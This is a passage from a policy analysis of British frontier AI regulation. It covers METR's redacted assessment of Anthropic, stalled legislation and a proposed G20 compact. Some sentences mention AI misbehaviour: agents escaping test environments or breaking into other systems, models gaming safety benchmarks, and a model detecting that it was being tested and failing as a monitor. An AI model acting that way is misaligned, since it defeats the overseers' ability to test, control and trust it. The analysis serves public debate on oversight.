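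An evaluator's independence is harder to show in a table. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for its work on the acceleration of research except free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse data.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concluded that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with such close ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argued that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

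Gyges wrote in September, a month before Anthropic published the terms. The promise not to veto publication answers some of the criticism, and METR's findings since then have been unflattering to the company. But the point about revoking access still applies, because an evaluator who expects to need access again next year has a reason to be careful with this year's report, even if nobody at the company applies pressure.

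Governments and AI companies recruit from the same small field. In her letter, Onwurah also complained that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, the public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it on AI. She called this "a clear conflict of interest". An official inspectorate would have legal powers, but it would need rules about who can move between it and the companies it inspects.

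Cotra (2026), who works at METR, thought in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people were talking about verification before the science could support it. Auditors can verify a company's accounts because accountants broadly agree on what the accounts should contain. AI companies don't make standard safety claims that an outsider could prove or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. A model may pass a safety benchmark only because its training taught it to do well on that benchmark. Cotra also thought that standards could not develop if everyone had to rely on evaluators' private judgement. If she is right, redaction is a bigger problem than in banking, because other researchers need the evidence to work out what a good check would look like.

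### The redacted report

At the hearing, Byrne said the redacted evidence was about AI safety work, but his letters to Anthropic show that he meant METR's November assessment. The redacted evidence is therefore more about the pace of development than the company's safety methods.

For that assessment, Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR kept the right to disclose any redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It used that right, and added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. This term placed little burden on Anthropic, but without it outsiders would not have known that most of the strongest evidence was missing.

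Anthropic could redact much more than the narrow categories it had described three weeks earlier. This may be because METR's work began in August, before the announcement. If the October terms cover METR's next assessment, Anthropic should find it harder to remove most of the key evidence again.

Earlier reviews had come out almost intact under terms that were no better. In the spring, METR studied the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions. In October, Anthropic could have vetoed a review of its work on misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, but it redacted nothing, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic,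 Hua and Barnes, 2026). Better access can make a report more reliable but also harder for others to check. The October review relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report. The November team saw far more, including data on computing power and staffing, so it had more secrets to leave out.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a commercial reason, but also one of safety, of a sort. If AI is already advancing too fast, publishing the methods that sped up one company could make the problem worse.

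*UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 27 November Byrne asked for the whole report, or an explanation of each redaction, by 4 December. White replied on the deadline and declined to provide the whole report or the missing information. She gave one explanation for all the redactions, the same one METR had received. She called the loss of outside scrutiny "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

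Byrne replied the same day that commercial sensitivity justified not publishing the material, but not withholding it from a committee that would read it in confidence. He wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. Byrne's argument is stronger, because competitors would learn nothing from a document that stayed confidential. Anthropic could reasonably worry about a leak, since the committee has 11 members as well as staff. It could reduce that risk by letting a few AISI specialists read the report and tell MPs whether the evidence supports METR's conclusion. In the letter, White praises the company's partnership with AISI but does not say whether the institute has seen the missing material.

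METR's assessment shows that voluntary verification can work up to a point. Outsiders gained access, reached a conclusion that was awkward for the company and published it. But Anthropic decided what everyone else could read. When an elected committee asked for more, the company was free to refuse, and did so four days after its chief executive had called for independent audits to be required by law.

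Byrne's committee has some power to get information, because Commons committees can order people in Britain to hand over documents. In 2018 one committee used this power on an American software executive who was visiting London with internal Facebook papers, and Parliament published many of the papers a few weeks later. But this power is limited, because Anthropic's records are mostly in California and the Commons has not fined anyone since 1666.

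## Choosing between voluntary principles and law

Anthropic could refuse Byrne's request because Britain has no law on frontier AI. In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The party has been in power for almost two and a half years, under two prime ministers, without introducing a bill.

### From a manifesto promise to a refusal

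The commitment weakened within weeks of the election. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's plans for the parliamentary session, ministers said only that they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" and listed no AI bill. In 2025 they put off a short bill, reportedly at first to stay in step with the Trump administration and later to prepare a broader one. That September, Whittaker's *Preparing for AI emergencies* still described a bill as "understood to be in development".

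Burnham's ministers inherited the problem. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that they were struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks to address. In September, Byrne had asked Narayan, the AI minister, about a letter on regulation supposedly sent to cabinet colleagues. Narayan denied sending one but ruled nothing out.

The government is late in responding to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which called for an AI bill and a new regulator in September. The response was due by 14 November but had not been given by 1 December, according to Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). Five days later, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave the clearest refusal so far in a BBC interview. *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) quoted him as saying that if Britain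 took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models", it would be "counterproductive". He argued that a law was "not something any one country could pass" because companies build the best models in the United States first and then, after a delay, in China.

Reynolds also rejected compulsory independent testing, as Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported. Six days earlier, Burnham had made independent verification one of his four guardrails. The two positions are compatible only if developers remain free to refuse verification.

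Reynolds's alternative was the present system, in which each regulator oversees AI in its own field, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). This works reasonably well for a bank that uses AI to approve loans, because the financial regulator already supervises the bank. It does much less to oversee the company that trained the model. If that company's agents escape their test environment in California, no British regulator is responsible for investigating why.

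### What the committees asked for

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' September report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), drew on ten evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions. The committee has twelve members, all MPs or peers, and half are Labour. Its report is mainly about how AI affects people now. The committee heard about systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, flag workers for discipline without good reason and scan faces in public without consent.

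The committee's main legal complaint was that developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. For example, if a council buys software to rank housing applicants and it marks down disabled people, an applicant can challenge the council. But the council never saw how the developer trained the model and probably could not have corrected it. The committee wanted whoever is best able to prevent the harm to be responsible for it. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law* (Rijo, 2026) reports 20 recommendations, including due diligence duties for developers and a ban on software that claims to infer people's emotions.

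Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee started with frontier models. In its November report, it set out ten gaps in Britain's safeguards and suggested that closing them might take several kinds of law at once, including a general duty on developers to prevent harm and new offences for misusing models. Byrne wrote after the hearing that Burnham had picked up many of the report's principles. The comparison below shows how far that is true.

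| Burnham's guardrail | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Joint Committee on Human Rights |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Controls on models inside the company; a power to restrict or halt deployment | A ban on the most dangerous uses |
| Transparency | Mandatory incident reports; safety evidence before release | People should know when AI plays a part in decisions about them |
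| Independent verification | A legal right of access to models; outside checks on safety claims | A single regulator that can monitor and enforce |
| AI for good, kept from bad actors | Stronger safeguards before releases that nobody can reverse; criminal penalties for misuse | Rules aimed at the riskiest uses, leaving room for growth |
| No equivalent | Definitions of acceptable risk; liability; protection for whistleblowers | Discrimination; privacy; redress |

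Byrne is right about the subjects the guardrails cover, since seven of his committee's ten gaps have some counterpart in them. But the committee wanted legal powers where Burnham made requests, and the difference matters most for human control. The first guardrail requires that "we" can step in when AI goes wrong. This describes good engineering if "we" means the developer, but if it means the government, it depends on a legal power to stop a deployment, which nobody has.

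The lack of a definition of acceptable risk would also weaken the third guardrail. An outside expert might find that a model completes a dangerous cyberattack in three of every hundred attempts. Without an agreed limit, the expert could report that figure but could not say whether the developer had failed, which would leave the developer to decide.

Protecting whistleblowers would take comparatively few resources, and employees can reveal problems that an outside evaluator would not know to look for. The committee's first witnesses in October were former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind.

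### Whether a law would cost Britain access

Reynolds argues that foreign developers would withhold their models from a country that regulates them, and that Britain has little power to stop them. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, noted that he made this argument at the end of a week of warnings from MI6 and the prime minister, so he almost certainly knew the case for acting.

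Britain has already lost access to AI models without passing any law, which weakens the argument that legislation would put access at risk. The US government cut off foreign users of Anthropic's Fable, and later asked American developers to keep new models from AISI. A British law could still give the US government or the companies another reason to withhold models, but ministers can't claim that the current voluntary arrangement keeps access safe.

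How a company would react depends on what the law required. Suppose a developer earns $2 billion a year in Britain, and a law delays each new model by two weeks while AISI tests it. Even if British customers paid nothing during those weeks, each delay would cost the company about $77 million. The real loss would be far smaller, because most customers would keep paying for the older model. Leaving Britain would cost the company the whole $2 billion a year. But with a six-month delay, British customers would always be a generation behind, which is close to the outcome Reynolds fears.

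The European Union already has a similar law, the AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Those duties began in August 2025, with fines scheduled from August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice that explains how to comply. Meta declined to sign, and in 2024 it had kept one of its models out of the EU because of uncertainty about the rules, but it did not leave the market. This suggests that regulation is more likely to delay some products or keep them out than to drive companies away. However, the EU has about six and a half times Britain's population, so companies will accept more regulation to stay there. Britain could offset some of that disadvantage by accepting the documents that developers prepare for the EU.

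American states have gone further in regulating AI than many people in Westminster seem to realise. In a Commons debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025), one MP warned that "intense lobbying killed" California's AI safety bill and that Britain would face the same pressure. The governor vetoed that bill in 2024, but he had signed a narrower one by the time of the debate. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. New York followed with a similar law, which is due to take effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

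These laws suggest that lobbying can narrow a bill without killing it. They also weaken Reynolds's claim that no single country could act, since a company that must already report an incident to California could send AISI a copy with almost no extra work. But California has more power than Britain over companies with headquarters in the state. Reynolds also has better grounds to fear retaliation from the White House than withdrawal by the companies. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and he might well object to a British one too. That same month the United States suspended a technology deal with Britain during a wider trade dispute.

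In the autumn, ministers seemed less worried about driving developers away. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that in mid-October the government had tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This is hard to reconcile with Reynolds's interview seven weeks later. If inspection powers would drive developers away, ministers should explain why they asked for them. If the clause survives, Britain could acquire a large part of a frontier AI law without introducing an AI bill.

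No British law would reach every developer. A Chinese developer that gives its model away, and has no office or paying customers in Britain, has no assets that a British court could seize. Rules on sales would also miss a model that a company uses only for its own research, unless Parliament required companies to disclose information about such models as a condition of selling any others. Companies would resist that requirement more than any other part of a law, but it would probably be the most valuable part, because AISI is largely concerned with what companies do before release.

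### Whether to act now or wait

The case for legislating now starts with the fact that companies can easily drop a voluntary commitment, as the 17-day interruption to AISI's access showed in the autumn. A legal duty might not have prevented the interruption, but it would have given the companies a reason to decline the White House's request. Washington would then have had to issue an order, or the companies would have had to hold back the British release, and either would have been harder to do quietly.

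Emergencies are an even better argument for legal powers. In 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, examined Britain's preparations for AI incidents and found that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". According to Whittaker, it called safeguards that rely on voluntary commitments "imperfect and fragile". Cooperation is most likely to fail when a company has just made an expensive mistake, and officials could not negotiate new terms during the first hours of an attack. Someone who shares Reynolds's preference for cooperation in normal times could still support legal powers for emergencies.

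People who favour waiting can reply that nobody knows enough to write good rules. *AI safety*, a Commons Library briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026), describes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Rules can also become outdated. The EU presumes that a model is risky enough for its strictest duties if training it took more than 10^25 calculations, but as methods improve, a dangerous model may need fewer.

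Parliament could deal with that by putting the duties in an Act and leaving the numbers to regulations, which ministers can update within weeks. MPs would lose some control, because Parliament can't amend most regulations and almost never rejects them. Some duties also don't depend on settled science. Researchers disagree about how to prove that a model is safe, but a company can report that its agents broke into another company's systems without resolving that question.

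The effect on investment is harder to judge. Byrne's committee cited estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, but argued that the country can't gain that much unless businesses and the public trust AI. A narrow law would cover a handful of developers, not the thousands of British firms that build on their models. But some of those developers decide where to put offices and data centres, and one that disliked the law could invest elsewhere. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends a clear timeline for any later bill, so that developers know what to expect. At the moment they have a manifesto promise, one minister who rules nothing out and another who rejects a law on television. That uncertainty may be worse for investors than a modest law.

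The last reason to wait is that a British law might clash with whatever the G20 agrees. But the agreement Burnham wants would come at Britain's own summit in November 2027, and the leaders may not reach one. Byrne's committee proposed working on both at once, and asked for evidence on a global convention alongside its recommendations for domestic law. That seems better, provided that a British bill leaves its technical standards open to later change. Other governments may also take Britain more seriously if it has already accepted the rules it is asking them to adopt.

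On the present evidence, the case for compulsory incident reports and access to models is strong, because these duties would demand little of companies and are close to what they already do elsewhere. The case for requiring a government licence before anyone trains a powerful model is weaker. Licensing would need agreed safety tests, which do not yet exist, and it is the measure most likely to cause the loss of access that Reynolds warned about.

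### Who wants a law

Most of the pressure in Parliament comes from Burnham's own party. Byrne, Chi Onwurah and Alex Sobel are all Labour MPs. Onwurah asked Narayan in September whether the government was considering "additional statutory requirements". Sobel, who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, said in its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that no country, including Britain, had an approach to AI that was "fit for purpose". He wanted a single regulator with the "teeth" to enforce the rules.

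Conservatives and Liberal Democrats hold five of the twelve seats on Sobel's committee and four of the eleven on Byrne's. Their presence makes the reports harder to dismiss as a Labour quarrel, but it does not commit either party to vote for a bill. The Conservatives chose not to regulate frontier developers when they were in government, though changing that position could win them votes. Ritchie argued in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that a bill could attract supporters of both Reform UK and the Greens, and cited polls showing up to 89% support for regulation. Such polls probably overstate how firm that support is, because people can favour regulation in general without having to accept later access to the newest models.

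Peers have been asking for legislation for longer. Lord Holmes, a Conservative, took his own AI regulation bill through the House of Lords in May 2024, but the general election ended its progress. In another debate in June 2026, a speaker called for an immediate "cross-sector, principles-based" bill (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The speaker quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, as calling the government's approach "increasingly out of step with public attitudes".

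Campaigners agree that a law is needed but want very different ones. Open Rights Group and its co-signatories asked for a bill based on human rights, with an independent regulator and no exemptions that would weaken people's protection. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, has written a complete draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, that would ban anyone from developing superintelligence in Britain. A short bill on incident reports would disappoint both groups.

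Some people from the industry also think voluntary rules are no longer enough. Jonathan Schwarz, a former DeepMind researcher, told Zeteo UK that AI companies were "past the stage" of regulating themselves. Amodei, who heads one of the largest developers, wants compulsory independent audits, but Reynolds is resisting them. David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture gives a British minister little reason to oppose such audits.

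Khan summarised the objection to Burnham's approach as "Principles are not laws." Burnham could fairly answer that he called his guardrails the start of a conversation, and that governments often try out principles before they legislate. But he has not said how long that conversation will last, or what happens to a company that ignores the guardrails in the meantime. If he had given companies a year to comply before introducing a bill, the principles would have put some pressure on them.

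### What a narrow bill could contain

A narrow bill would apply only to companies that develop the most capable models and sell access to them in Britain, currently perhaps half a dozen. They would have to give AISI access to models before release, tell it about more capable models they already use internally, and report serious incidents by a fixed deadline. The bill would legally protect employees who passed safety concerns to the government. As a last resort, a minister could briefly suspend a model's sale in Britain, subject to appeal in court.

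A law would need an enforcer, but giving AISI the power to fine companies might spoil the cooperation that makes its tests useful. The Tony Blair Institute describes one alternative, in which ministers hold interim powers while the government decides whether to create a new regulator. AISI could then keep testing models and advise the minister, who would decide on penalties. But the same ministers are seeking investment from these companies, so a bill should require ministers to publish their reasons whenever they reject AISI's advice.

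The bill would leave out most of what the human rights committee wanted. For example, an incident report about agents in California would not help a housing applicant who suffered discrimination. The government could address those problems in a second bill, though applicants have reason to doubt such promises after what happened to the first. A single bill covering everything would be fairer to them but much slower, since it would affect every employer, council and police force that uses AI.

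Even a short bill has to go through many steps to become law. Officials usually consult, and then specialist lawyers draft the text. In the Commons, the first reading is a formality. MPs debate the bill's purpose at second reading, examine it line by line in committee, consider further changes at report stage and approve the result at third reading. The Lords go through the same stages, the two Houses settle their differences, and the King gives his assent. Ministers may then need to make regulations before companies have to do anything.

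If Burnham decided on a bill in January 2027, three months of consultation and six of drafting would put it before Parliament in October. If Parliament took a year to pass it and the regulations took another six months, the duties would start in April 2029, a few months before the latest possible date for the next general election. If he waited until Britain's G20 summit in November 2027 to begin, the same process would run past the election.

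He could move faster by skipping the consultation, since the committees have already gathered a lot of evidence, and introducing a short bill in May 2027. If it passed in eight months and its duties took effect on assent, it could be in force by January 2028. That is optimistic by the standard of recent bills. The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 and still has not passed it. The Online Safety Act took 19 months to get through Parliament, and its first main duties began almost a year and a half after that.

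Parliament can also legislate within days if it has to. In March 2020 it passed the Coronavirus Act in less than a week, partly because officials had already drafted a bill for a flu pandemic. Burnham could have officials draft an AI bill now, even if he agrees with Reynolds that this is the wrong time to introduce it.

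## Seeking an international agreement

Burnham wants other governments to agree on AI safeguards before he introduces a dedicated law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This makes some sense because most of the companies he is worried about are based abroad. But he can't make other countries agree, and the president of the United States, the country whose agreement matters most, told the United Nations in September that he rejects global control of AI.

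### What the G20 presidency allows

The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, which together produce 85% of the world's output, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). The group has no founding treaty or permanent staff, and it cannot fine anyone. The member that runs it each year chooses the priorities, calls the meetings, invites guests and writes the first draft of what the leaders will sign. Officials known as sherpas, one for each leader, then negotiate the draft.

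Setting the agenda gives the summit's host real power. The UK government's *Growth and opportunity set to be at the heart of UK-hosted G20* shows that when Starmer confirmed in November 2025 that Britain would host, he planned to use the summit to promote global growth. Burnham did not need anyone's permission to put AI at the top of the agenda instead.

Getting members to agree is much harder, because G20 texts normally need everyone's consent. In September China accepted only part of a statement by finance ministers, objecting to language on trade imbalances and debt, according to MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026). The G20 (2026) published it as a "chair's statement", which hosts use when they cannot get full agreement. In 2025 the United States stayed away from the Johannesburg summit and declined to join its declaration, according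 to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. The other members went ahead, but their declaration did not commit the United States to anything.

Even a text that every leader signs is only a political promise. Trump could endorse the Manchester Compact and change American policy the next day, and no court could stop him.

Burnham hopes to repeat what Gordon Brown did in 2009, when Britain last chaired the group, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis. At Brown's London summit, leaders pledged an extra $1.1 trillion for the world economy and set up the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates standards for financial regulation. The board can't force countries to adopt these standards, but members put them into their own laws and review one another's progress. That would be a good design for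 AI. However, Brown's guests met six months after a major bank had collapsed and could all see the damage at home, whereas Burnham is asking leaders to act on a danger that AISI itself calls highly uncertain.

### The timetable

On 30 November Burnham said that AISI would publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami. That meeting is on 14 and 15 December, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). AISI therefore had two weeks at most to publish the proposals, and other governments will have only days to read them before the meeting.

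Britain takes over the presidency later in December. The Manchester summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027, 347 days after the end of the Miami summit. The deadline for agreeing a text is earlier, because ministers usually settle it before their leaders arrive. This year's hosts got innovation ministers to agree principles on new technology on 2 September, 103 days before the Miami summit. On the same schedule, Britain would need agreement by mid-August 2027, after about eight months of negotiation.

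### What the Compact has yet to define

So far the Manchester Compact consists of a name, an aim and the four guardrails. Burnham has not said whether he wants all G20 members to sign or would accept a smaller group, or whether companies would sign too. He has not set a threshold for which models the Compact would cover. He also has not explained who would check compliance or what would happen to a country that broke its promise.

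Enikos reports that Britain's first task will be to win agreement on technical standards for developing advanced AI. This could fill some of the gaps, since a standard might specify which tests a developer must run and how it must record the results. A foreign government would still need much more than a standard to tell whether a developer was complying.

| Guardrail | What the Compact would have to specify | What another country would need to see |
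|---|---|---|
| Human control | Which models it covers, how quickly staff must be able to stop one, and what rate of failure is acceptable | Monitoring records and shutdown drills, including for models the company uses only internally |
| Transparency | What counts as an incident, the deadline for reporting it, and who receives the report | Reports from victims and whistleblowers, to compare with the company's own |
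| Independent verification | Who counts as independent, and whether countries accept one another's checks | The evaluator's contract, terms of access and list of redactions |
| AI for good, kept from bad actors | Which uses are forbidden, and when a developer may publish a model's weights | How the company screens customers and protects its models from theft |

Human control would be the hardest to check. Faisal reported that AISI wrote to Burnham that there are "no known methods for ensuring" that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. When AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, the model suspected in 85% of runs that someone was examining it. It also missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed, and in 51% when it could see the written reasoning of the model. A foreign inspector would learn little from a short test about how such a model behaves in ordinary use,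 and could not safely leave the checking to another AI.

Arms control treaties are an imperfect guide to an AI agreement because compliance would be harder to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a satellite image of a data centre does not show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Most of the evidence is inside the companies, so the US and China would have to let foreign inspectors into them, which neither is likely to do soon.

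It might be more realistic for each country to test its own developers' models and for other countries to repeat some of the tests. Suppose American officials ran 100 tests on a model and AISI repeated ten of them, chosen at random. If 20 of the original results were wrong, there would be about a 90% chance that AISI's sample included at least one of them. AISI would need access to the same version of the model, but not a permanent office in California.

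Somebody must also be able to punish breaches. Governments would sign the Compact, but companies would have to change what they do, and most governments cannot yet compel them. A signatory without a law on frontier AI could promise that its developers would report incidents but have no way to make them. Britain is in that position. In September, British officials threatened AI companies with legislation to get full visibility of new models, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Reynolds has since weakened that threat by arguing publicly against a law.

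### The American position

Trump addressed the UN General Assembly on 22 September, a few hours before Burnham. He said his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control" for AI, which he renamed "super intelligence". He said his government would encourage the technology, "not rein it in", and watch it through the Department of Justice. Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" that could help draw up "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI.

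Burnham's case for Britain was that it is America's closest ally, has deep ties with the EU and works with China, India and Brazil. These relationships would help if the main powers wanted a deal but did not trust one another enough to reach it, but they help less when one of them doesn't want a deal. Trump left some room for an agreement, because he objected to global control but accepted that his own government should monitor AI. An agreement in which each country supervises its own companies would be easier for him to sign than one that gives foreigners authority over American firms.

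The United States has also used its own G20 presidency to promote nearly the opposite of what Burnham wants. On 1 September a White House official said Washington would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). The next day, innovation ministers meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, agreed *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026). The principles encourage governments to rely on existing regulators in each sector, avoid creating new ones for AI and consider the downsides of delaying useful products (The Star, *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*, 2026). They also favour rules aimed at harm that has already occurred over those aimed at hypothetical risks. China, Russia and Europe all backed them (TechRepublic, *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*, 2026).

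Britain did too. The principles are not binding, but Trump plans to present them to the leaders in Miami for formal adoption. Two weeks after telling MPs that AI could outrun human control, Burnham will have to decide whether to endorse them. Under the principles, governments would concentrate on harms they can already demonstrate, but the harm AISI warns about may not be demonstrable until it is too late to prevent.

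If he does endorse it, the Compact could still survive. The Carolina Principles also urge governments and companies to work more closely on vetting new technologies, which is roughly AISI's job. The ministers' accompanying statement covers technical standards, as MeriTalk noted. Burnham could present AISI's proposals as a way to carry out what members have already agreed, with existing institutes doing the checking instead of a new regulator. This would make the Compact more acceptable to Washington, but it would probably also remove any penalties.

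American policy is less settled than Trump's speech suggested. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) described divisions among his advisers in September. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) argued that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" put him at odds even with China's leader, Xi Jinping. The White House also reversed its attempt to delay AISI's access to new models. None of this amounts to support for a compact, and neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have responded publicly to Burnham's proposal in the days after the hearing.

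### China, Europe and the Nordic proposal

China has been building its own international organisation. On 16 July, 29 countries, not including the United States, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in China, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two countries as moving further apart over the summer.

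Beijing's recent complaints are about agreements that exclude it. In November the United States and nine partners in Pax Silica, an American initiative on technology supply chains, signed a declaration on sensitive technologies and infrastructure. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, objected to it. A G20 agreement would include China from the start, which should make it more attractive to Beijing. But Chinese officials might question Britain's neutrality, since Burnham used the same trip to the UN to announce an AI defence partnership with the United States. They could also sign a statement about human control without letting any outsider examine a Chinese model.

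The United States and China have agreed on a principle of this kind before. Both accepted that humans, not AI, should have the authority to launch nuclear weapons, according to the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Each government had its own reasons to want that rule, and neither lost business by keeping it. Burnham's first guardrail, however, would apply to products that earn companies billions and to research in which each country fears falling behind the other.

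The European Union has less to lose from a compact, because the AI Act already imposes similar duties on developers. Its main concern would probably be that companies could use a text weaker than its own law to argue that Europe should relax its rules. At the Paris AI summit in 2025, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, defended regulation by saying "We need these rules for AI to move forward", according to Worthy News' *Britain, US Decline To Sign AI Accord Over ‘Global Governance’ Worries*. Yet European ministers accepted the Carolina Principles too, so Burnham can't assume that the EU will fight hard for stricter wording.

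More than 20 countries, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, have joined a proposal from Norway and Finland for global rules on AI, but Britain has not. Darren Jones, a former Labour cabinet minister, called these countries Britain's "natural allies" and urged Burnham to sign. He suspected the government wanted to stay close to the United States partly to protect AISI's special access to American models. Burnham replied, in effect, that his G20 plan would bring together initiatives like Norway's.

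If the reason was to protect access, it did not work. News came out that same week that the White House wanted to restrict access. Signing the Nordic proposal might have irritated Washington further, but it would have given Britain more than 20 partners before the G20 talks began. Burnham could still sign it, and build a smaller agreement with the countries backing it if the full G20 won't go far enough.

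### What earlier summits achieved

Britain began this kind of diplomacy in November 2023, when Rishi Sunak held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and agreed to cooperate on understanding the risks, but the declaration did not require them to do anything specific.

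Smaller agreements made around the summit were more useful. Some governments and leading developers agreed that public bodies should test new models before release, and AISI's voluntary access to models dates from this agreement. Governments at the summit also commissioned an international scientific report on AI risks. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including one from China, promised to publish the levels of risk at which they would stop developing or releasing a model. The companies set these limits themselves and decide whether a model has reached them.

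At the Paris summit in February 2025, some 60 countries, including France, China and India, signed a declaration on open, inclusive and ethical AI. The United States and Britain refused. The US vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that governments should put growth ahead of safety. Starmer said Britain could not agree to every part of the text and would join only initiatives that served the national interest, according to Charter 97's *UK And US Refuse To Sign International AI Declaration*. His spokesperson said the declaration lacked practical clarity about global governance.

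Other governments could fairly make that complaint about the Manchester Compact today. The refusal also makes it harder for Burnham to criticise a country that stays out because it dislikes a few sentences. The summits' titles had also moved away from the subject. Paris hosted an AI Action Summit, and India followed with an AI Impact Summit in February 2026.

The record suggests that countries readily sign agreements that require little of them, and that most practical progress comes from a few governments, companies and technical bodies working on narrow problems. Burnham's decision to begin with AISI's standards fits that pattern better than his ambition for a single global set of rules.

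### Whether a compact is worth pursuing

An agreement without the United States and China would not cover most of the companies that develop frontier AI, but it would still have some value because those companies want customers elsewhere. The other G20 members produce roughly half of the group's output, so together they are about as large a market as the United States and China combined. If they all required the same incident report before a model went on sale, few companies would give up that market to avoid filing it. But companies might well give it up, at least for a while, to avoid handing over details of an unreleased model. A smaller agreement could therefore get information about products on sale, but not much about the internal research that worries AISI most.

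Burnham has partly conceded the objection that a year is too long, telling MPs that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027, The Straits Times reported. AI models took about eight months to go from beating AISI's weakly defended test network to beating its hardest one, roughly as long as Britain has to negotiate. A capability threshold that looks cautious in January could be out of date before anyone signs it. The Compact could name a group of experts to update the thresholds, as governments already do for many technical standards. Willing countries could also start using AISI's proposals in the spring, before Manchester.

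In the meantime, Burnham has offered other governments the "capabilities and expertise" of AISI. For a country such as Brazil, which would need years to build a similar institute, this help could be more useful than another declaration. AISI could train Brazilian testers, help them use its free software and run joint tests on models that are already public. Officials who had run such tests would also be better able to judge what the Compact should require.

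The offer is harder to fulfil for unreleased models. Companies give AISI access to these in confidence. The White House was uneasy even about Britain's early access, and would surely object more strongly if AISI shared the results with governments Washington trusts less. Burnham hasn't said which countries can take up the offer or what they would get, and AISI's hundred or so technical staff can't do much for all of them while also testing every new model for Britain.

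In June the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to set rules and standards for AI, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). One set of standards is cheaper for companies to follow than twenty, and it would stop rivals from gaining an advantage by cutting corners. The executives may help Burnham most by lobbying the White House for common rules, since Trump has more reason to listen to them than to a British prime minister.

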